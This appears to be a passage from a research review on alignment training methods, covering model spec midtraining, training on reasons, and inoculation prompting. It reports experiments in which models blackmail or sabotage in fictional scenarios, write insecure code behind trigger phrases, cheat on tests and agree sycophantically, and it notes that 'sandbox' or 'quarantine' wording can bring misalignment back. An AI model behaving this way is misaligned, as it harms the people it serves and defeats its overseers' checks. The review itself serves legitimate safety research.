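|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The baseline also taught reasons, so the comparison is partly about whether a model encounters them in documents or in its own answers. After midtraining, even training on conversations without written reasoning worked better than the baseline on both models. But on Qwen3-32B, the baseline alone achieved 40 of the 47 points of improvement.

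The advantage also depends on how much fine-tuning data the developer has. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Midtraining helped at every size, and on Qwen3-32B it matched the baseline with about a tenth of the conversations. With the most data, however, both methods brought Qwen3-32B close to zero, so the test could no longer show a difference between them. The documents may have made learning faster there without changing what the model learned. These results come from a single training run, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining might add little to extensive training on reasoning.

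In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that for the email scenarios, the team trained the models on the documents after they had already learned to act as assistants, because the team wanted to know whether the method would reduce misalignment in production models. Of the two experiments, then, only the cheese experiment followed the four steps in their intended order.

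### Rules, reasons and subrules

A specification that explains its rules is also longer and more detailed than one that only lists them. To test whether the detail alone would help, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third added enough subrules to make it as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for all three.

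Both additions reduced harmful actions in the email scenarios. Reasons had a clearer advantage in preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this happened, in per cent.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

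On Qwen2.5, subrules reduced misuse by 8 points and reasons reduced it by 18. Extra detail may therefore explain part of the benefit of reasons, but probably not all of it. On Qwen3, little misuse was left for either to prevent.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) made a similar comparison and found little difference. The study trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest and preferring certain cheeses. One constitution gave no reasons. In another, the stated reason for following the rules was that the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to support America. For example, the model was to avoid harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

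The models learned these reasons. When the researchers asked the models to explain a choice, the second cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. On the email scenarios, the third took harmful actions about as often as the original model, and the other two somewhat more often. This fits the idea that reasons help, but each constitution had only one training run, so the difference may be due to chance. Khursheed and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any constitution across their tests of misalignment, honesty and capability.

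They also trained the models further with rewards for answering certain harmful requests. Afterwards, all three gave harmful answers about equally often and were about equally likely to argue that their rule against harm didn't apply. When asked how to shop with stolen credit card details, the second model reasoned that this was a "non-lethal crime", and the third that the user only wanted an analysis. The third model's reason for the rule should have counted against helping, since people would hardly trust an AI that assists thieves, but the model did not draw that conclusion.

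The two results are compatible if the quality of a reason matters. Li and colleagues explained what was wrong with the harmful actions themselves, whereas the pro-American constitution justified honesty and avoiding harm only indirectly. The smaller model and the rewards for breaking the rules may also have contributed to the difference. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to state a reason without behaving much differently because of it.

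### Demonstrations and reasoning in Claude's training

Anthropic faced the problem in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in fictional scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a remedy. The researchers measured agentic misalignment as the average rate of harmful actions across three kinds of scenario, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22%.

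They first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios, totalling 30 million tokens, in which the assistant declined to do harm. This lowered the rate only to 15%, although the scenarios closely resembled the test.

They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario with extra instructions in the prompt. One instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and work openly within society's rules. The researchers removed the instructions before training and again kept only the answers that avoided the harmful action. These answers were more likely to discuss ethics and values. Training on the best set of them lowered the rate to about 3%, and enlarging that set to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

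A third dataset, much less like the test, consisted of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold and explains why that decision belongs to people who know the grid. It also recommends finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of scenarios.

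| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22 |
| scenarios with harmless actions | 30 million | 15 |
| scenarios with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3 |
| a larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1 |
| advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice in several stages and tested the effect of skipping each of two stages. When they skipped the stage in which Claude improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error. When they skipped the last stage, in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with the relevant part of the constitution, the rate rose to 19%. Almost all of the benefit therefore depended on the rewriting.

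They also trained models directly on documents about the constitution, a method close to model spec midtraining. The documents imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and some were stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set that emphasised these stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Performance was still improving at 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tried. When they converted the documents into questions and answers, the model learned the constitution's content less well.

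The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning that trained a small Claude model to avoid harm. But Khursheed and colleagues point out that this later training did not reward the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

### Did the reasons do the work?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The experiments only partly support this, because the answers with more reasoning also differed from the rest in other ways.

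The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the difference between 15% and 3%. Every answer in both the original and the regenerated scenarios avoided the harmful action, so the action itself cannot explain the difference. Dataset size cannot explain it either, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset.

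The quality of the answers is harder to rule out. In a sample of the original data, an assistant that assesses ship repairs already gives a brief reason for refusing to sabotage a competing system, saying that this would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. Before the final rewriting, the advice came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and an answer about an ethical dilemma would usually also contain some reasons. Yet this advice only brought the rate down from 22% to 19%. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, but it may also have changed the tone, the thoroughness or the practical suggestions. A useful control would improve the answers in these other respects without adding anything about values.

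Other results in the work show that reasons are not the only thing that helps. Reinforcement learning reduced misalignment somewhat faster when descriptions of tools were added to conversations about harmful requests, although the tools were useless for the task and the descriptions gave no reasons. The stories about AI narrated the characters' motives and decisions, but Kutasov and colleagues grant that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked. Their explanation is that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. On this view, a story without any argument can still help by changing how the model predicts an AI will act.

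Anthropic also designed most of the tests. The advice looked very unlike the test scenarios, which is the best protection against a misleading result. In an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did better overall than models trained on either set of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios alone, almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. This evidence makes it less likely that the advice only taught the model to pass one test, though it still comes from the developer.

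### A follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also tried both kinds of training. It wrote a list of desirable traits for Gemini 3 Flash, then generated documents in which Gemini displays the traits and conversations in which an assistant shows them without mentioning them. The team produced the assistant's answers much as Anthropic had, by putting the relevant trait in a stronger model's prompt, having that model refine its answer, and removing the trait from the prompt before training.

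The team tested the trained models on four kinds of task that differed from the training conversations. One was the familiar scenario with company email. In the others, the model had to avoid confirming a simulated patient's delusions, respect ethical limits under pressure to perform, and keep its traits through five turns with an adversary. Training on the conversations improved behaviour in all four. Training on the documents helped in most, and often added to the benefit of the conversations, without a significant loss of general ability.

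The team spent many weeks on midtraining that did not work and often damaged the model's abilities. Models from these early attempts could describe the traits better but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The successful documents specified which trait a model was showing, how, and why the action was an example of it. They also drew on a fuller description of how to weigh the traits against each other. The team suspects that these changes helped but did not test them separately, so the work is stronger evidence for training on documents and conversations than for the importance of reasons.

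The trained model began 52% of its answers by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. The team removed training answers with this pattern and retrained the model, which reduced the share to 41%. Removing answers that began with emotional reassurance reduced that habit from 26% to 20%. Neither change made the model noticeably better or worse at resisting delusions, so these two habits were probably not responsible for its improvement on that test, although the filtering reduced them without eliminating them.

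Good replies can also teach the wrong lesson when too many of them are alike. To teach the model to act on its own only when appropriate, the team trained it on replies that asked for clarification of vague requests. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?", because nothing in the training data taught it to distinguish vague requests from clear ones.

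### Learning a belief from reactions

Training data can convey a reason without stating it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Another language model wrote the reactions from the point of view of someone who held one of six beliefs: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of each. There were about 343 reactions for each belief. A filter removed any that explained the speaker's own thinking, and very few contained a word for the belief itself.

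The test was a questionnaire with 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one for each belief. Some questions were about the person's immediate reaction, as in training. Others were about how the person would describe themselves, what rules they lived by, how they coped, what they noticed or why they thought something had happened. On these other types of question, which weren't used in training, the models chose the reply that matched their trained belief one time in six before training and 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterwards.

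Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect. The shift was larger than a general tendency towards positive or negative answers would explain, though models trained to feel unlovable moved even more towards feeling worthless. When Wu and colleagues trained only on the reactions from which the belief was hardest to infer, the effect on untrained questions stayed as large relative to the effect on trained questions.

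The beliefs also changed how the models answered factual questions, although nothing in the training data concerned such questions. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained to feel incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to feel capable. Without the "I don't know" option, the two versions did about equally well, so training models to feel incapable had not made them less knowledgeable.

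This makes Claude's improvement harder to explain. A rewritten answer contains reasons, but it also expresses the outlook of someone who takes other people's interests seriously, and a model might learn that outlook without using the reasons. Wu and colleagues also found that the size of the shift depended on how the reactions were presented. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Stories about an admirable AI could work in a similar way, by presenting a character instead of an argument.

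However, Wu and colleagues scored the questionnaire by calculating which of the six replies the model gave the highest probability, not by having it write an answer. When they corrected for how probable each reply was after a neutral prompt, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The models seem to have acquired a general preference for certain kinds of statement, largely regardless of the situation. The change in "I don't know" answers is better evidence that the training affected behaviour beyond the questionnaire.

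### When examples contradict the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how much the effect of training documents depends on the fine-tuning examples that follow. In their invented world, a model assigns trading runs to crews, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following the Charter, a set of rules about who is qualified and whose turn it is. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who had one motive or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both motives led to the same choice.

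As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what the model did when the motives conflicted. The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the assignments with cases in which the opposite motive took priority.

| Motive described in the documents | Choices that fit it, ambiguous examples only (%) | Choices that fit it, with 2% conflicting examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| follow the Charter | 90 | 13 |
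| choose the cheapest crew | 92 | 46 |

So little data could outweigh so many documents because the other 98% of the examples gave no evidence about the motive. Suppose the documents leave the model with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the Charter. An assignment on which the motives agree is equally probable under both, so even thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. If each conflicting assignment is twice as probable under the profit motive, four of them change the odds to 9 to 16, and 164 make the documents practically irrelevant. A learner that trusts its examples should respond in this way. This is dangerous because real training data contain mistakes, and a few mistakes may happen to be the only examples that distinguish the intended motive from another.

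Questions about the Charter would not have revealed the change. The model trained with conflicting examples still answered correctly about the rules, and it expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as the model trained without those examples. A developer therefore has to test how a model behaves when its motives conflict, as well as how it answers questions about those motives.

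The documents also worked less well for rules that the examples never showed. In a separate experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses and always followed the Charter. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after reading about them, compared with 19% for a model that had not. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of these two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. This limitation is more serious than the sensitivity to conflicting examples, because a specification is most useful for situations that nobody has demonstrated.

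When Baines and colleagues replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments, the documents had much less influence on another Gemma model. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later training on reasoning.

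Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones used here. The Charter is mainly a list of procedures, so the experiments test whether a model keeps a motive it has read about, not whether a good argument for the motive would make it last longer.

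## Prompts that account for unwanted behaviour during training

Training data often contain behaviour that the developer doesn't want a model to learn. For example, a set of programming answers may help teach a model Python even though the code cheats on its tests, and correcting every answer may cost too much. Inoculation prompting leaves the answers unchanged but adds a prompt to the training examples requesting the unwanted trait. If the trait is speaking Spanish, the prompt could be "You always speak in Spanish." When the developer removes the prompt at test time, the model shows much less of the trait than one trained on the same answers without the prompt.

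An inoculation prompt works like an explanation because it gives the learner another reason for the behaviour, although it is an instruction and doesn't give reasons why an answer is right or wrong. When an assistant answers an English question in Spanish, the obvious conclusion is that it speaks Spanish to everyone. If the prompt asked for Spanish, the answer may only show that the assistant follows instructions. Inoculation prompts are meant to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading, whereas documents that give reasons for wanted behaviour are meant to make a model apply it more widely.

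### Learning one trait without the other

Two groups developed the method independently and published it in October 2025 under the same name. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When the training prompts included an instruction to use Spanish, the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often used capitals, though less than it did without the instruction. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

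A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, separated the traits more cleanly. The table shows how often it produced each combination when the test prompt told it to be a helpful assistant and be concise. No training answer showed either combination.

| Prompt during training | English in capitals (%) | Spanish without capitals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | 2 | 0 |
| asks for Spanish | 75 | 0 |
| asks for capitals | 0 | 96 |

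The first result depended on the test prompt. Without the request to be concise, the model trained with the Spanish prompt produced English in capitals only 35% of the time.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated this effect in GPT-4.1 by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example. The same prompt also worked when the training examples showed cheating on tasks, or even harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt accounted for the malice but not the code.

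Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models could still learn a useful skill from flawed data.

| Model | Flaw in the training data | What the added prompt said |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | code that passes only the test shown | write code that works only for this test |
| Llama 3 8B | restaurant reviews that mention ambience always have high scores | reviews about ambience have higher scores |
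| Gemma 2B | the assistant always agrees with the user, who is always right | the user's solution is correct |
| Qwen 2 7B | persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | write a mean and disrespectful reply |

In all four cases, some of the prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour and largely preserved the skill. With two of the four coding prompts, Qwen 2 wrote more correct solutions after training than before, although every training answer was an example of cheating. Adding a safety instruction only at test time generally worked less well.

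For the restaurant reviews, the most effective wording was closer to an explanation than to an instruction. Telling the model that reviews about ambience have higher scores worked better than telling it to give those reviews higher scores.

### Why the prompt has to fit the behaviour

Any difference between the training and test prompts might keep a trait from appearing in the test. Both groups therefore tried prompts that had nothing to do with the trait, a control similar to shuffling explanations. Tan and colleagues had a successful prompt about code with subtle errors, and they wrote a placebo that closely resembled it but didn't mention the errors. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless string prevented emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that "Do not write any code in C#" did much worse than prompts about cheating. They also found that prompts about food or shoe size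 did much worse than prompts about ambience.

The prompt also has to describe when the behaviour occurs. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger phrase in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. A model trained this way gives malicious answers only when the trigger is present. Training prompts that called the assistant evil did little to prevent this, but prompts that said it was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token largely prevented it, even though they didn't name the trigger.

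A prompt can acquire a suitable meaning during earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers only. The model began to answer in German as Bob too if the prompt in this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant", but it kept answering in Spanish as Bob if the prompt was "You are Alice". The Alice prompt did not have this effect on a model that skipped the first stage, though that model had also never learned that Bob spoke Spanish. In another version, where Alice stood for capital letters, the Alice prompt worked less well than a direct request for capitals.

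### Explaining away

In probability theory, one cause can explain away another. Wet grass suggests that it has rained, but much less so if the sprinkler was on. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, apply this idea to inoculation prompts and several related methods. They start with training that maximises a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. If the reward combines independent scores for several properties of an answer, the best possible model satisfies

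$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to input x, cᵢ scores how well the answer shows property i, β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to the original, and K(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each property adds its own term to what the model has to learn. Let u be an unwanted property that the reward happens to favour, and let P_u be a prompt that asks for it. Suppose that adding this prompt multiplies the probability of each answer by roughly its score for u, raised to some power λ:

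$$\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,P_u)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\approx c_u(x,y)^{\lambda}$$

On a log scale, the prompt already supplies λ log c_u, so a model trained with it only has to learn the remaining (1/β − λ) log c_u. If λ equals 1/β, the model has nothing left to learn about u, and the terms for the other properties are unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning on example answers. Suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.4 under a prompt that asks for Spanish, and half of the training answers are in Spanish. The log-probability still to be learned is then

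- without the added prompt: ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.91
- with the added prompt: ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22

Before training begins, the prompt raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 40%, which is about 94% of the increase in log-probability needed to reach 50%. Training under the prompt then raises the odds of Spanish from 2:3 to 1:1, a factor of 1.5. If this change carries over fully to the neutral prompt, the odds there rise from 1:99 to 1.5:99, and the model speaks Spanish about 1.5% of the time instead of 50%. If the prompt does not affect the probability of capital letters, the model must still learn the capital letters entirely from training.

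Wichers and colleagues give a similar formula. The change in a trait under the neutral prompt is k(T* − T), where T* is the trait level that training rewards, T is the original model's level under the added prompt, and k measures how well the change carries over. In their tests with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1. The formula predicts that the prompts that best elicit a trait before training will also best prevent the model from learning it. The correlation between elicitation and prevention was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.57 for agreement with the user.

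The formula also predicts when the method will block something useful. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, using a prompt that told it to be playful. The model learned neither trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt accounted for both. When the training answers were playful and brief, and the prompt told the model to be brief, only brevity was blocked.

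One result fits the account less well. None of the coding prompts made the original Qwen 2 model cheat, yet they prevented it from learning to cheat. According to the account, a prompt that doesn't make cheating more likely shouldn't reduce how much the model learns to cheat. One possible explanation is that the prompts did make cheating more likely, but it remained too rare to appear in a modest sample of answers. The account is about log-probabilities, so a prompt could have a large effect by making cheating a thousand times more likely, even if cheating was still very rare. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

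If the account is right, other ways of cancelling the same term should also work. Bhalla and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B undesirable habits, such as bringing goblins into its explanations, by altering about 5% of its training data. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced these habits. Two other methods did too: subtracting a score for the habit from the reward, and shifting the model's internal activations towards the habit during training.

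### When the trait returns

The calculation above applies to a neutral prompt. Under the training prompt, the model becomes slightly more likely to speak Spanish, so the trait can still be elicited. Tan and colleagues could easily bring back emergent misalignment with the prompt "You are evil". They were surprised that "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree, although neither prompt had appeared in training.

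A related problem affects training data with an innocent context. Betley and colleagues had found that training on insecure code causes no emergent misalignment if the user requests the code for educational purposes. When Tan and colleagues gave a model trained on such requests the prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", it sometimes produced misaligned answers, while the original model produced none.

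A user's prompt may happen to resemble the training prompt. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* by inventing a token that no user's prompt would contain. The new token had no meaning for the model, so they first trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents described AI systems that misbehave in a special mode named by the token but behave well elsewhere. They then trained the model on harmful advice about medicine, money and extreme sports, with prompts that placed it in this mode.

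When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and showed other kinds of misalignment 17% of the time. The rates were 49% and 41% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting led to even less risky advice and about the same amount of other misalignment.

O'Brien and colleagues then added "in sandbox mode" and similar phrases to the test prompt, still without the invented token.

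| Mode named in the test prompt | Risky advice (%) | Other misalignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21 | 17 |
| sandbox | 38 | 27 |
| simulation | 43 | 33 |
| quarantine | 51 | 37 |

The word "quarantine" removed the whole benefit for risky advice and most of it for other misalignment. Before the training on harmful advice, all four prompts produced no risky advice and 2% other misalignment, so the phrases alone did not cause these results.

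The documents worked better when O'Brien and colleagues rewarded harmful advice through reinforcement learning instead. With the most varied set of documents, misalignment without the token stayed close to zero in every run, whereas with ordinary inoculation prompting it spread in at least one run.

### Meaning or wording

O'Brien and colleagues also tested altered prompts on models that had learned through reinforcement learning to give harmful advice while following formatting instructions. The models often still showed misaligned behaviour when the researchers negated the prompt or replaced the token with English synonyms. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, and between two sets of test questions. These models had also been trained on the documents about the token, so the result may not apply to ordinary inoculation prompts.

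O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the models responded more to the token than to its meaning in context. The negated prompts support this, because they contain the token but make the opposite claim. However, the models also responded to synonyms, which they would not have done if they had learned only the token. Together, these results suggest that the models associated misbehaviour with a topic, roughly special testing modes, and were little affected by what the prompt said about it. The effect of "You write secure code" in the other study fits this interpretation.

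Some results seem to depend on exact words. Gemma became much less likely to agree with wrong answers after training with "Behave as if the above solution is correct", but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt far less effective. Against emergent misalignment, "You are malicious" worked much better than "You are evil".

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote lists of numbers under a prompt that told it to love owls. A model trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Prompts about loving or hating owls prevented the increase when used during training, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give the word "owl" more prominence. If so, the prompts about hating owls worked because the model had learned little more than an emphasis on that word.

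Other prompts had effects that closely matched their content. When Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma with prompts that asked it to praise the user, the trained model praised users less but still agreed with their wrong answers, a behaviour the prompts had not accounted for.

A model might also tie the trait to any distinctive feature of the training prompt, regardless of the prompt's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), whom O'Brien and colleagues cite, call this conditionalisation. It can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant prompts fail, but it may be part of it. O'Brien and colleagues tried documents in which the special mode had harmless effects or none, such as making the AI relate every question to baking. These still reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points on average and other misalignment by about 13, compared with 31.5 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour.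 The formatting instructions had also become a trigger, since adding similar ones to the test questions made the models that had read the documents more misaligned but barely affected the model trained with ordinary inoculation prompts.

In a separate series of models, the rate of risky advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model learned from the extra documents that AI systems misbehave, but not that they do so only in the special mode. Other research has found that models struggle to learn negated and conditional statements from documents, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether this caused the increase.
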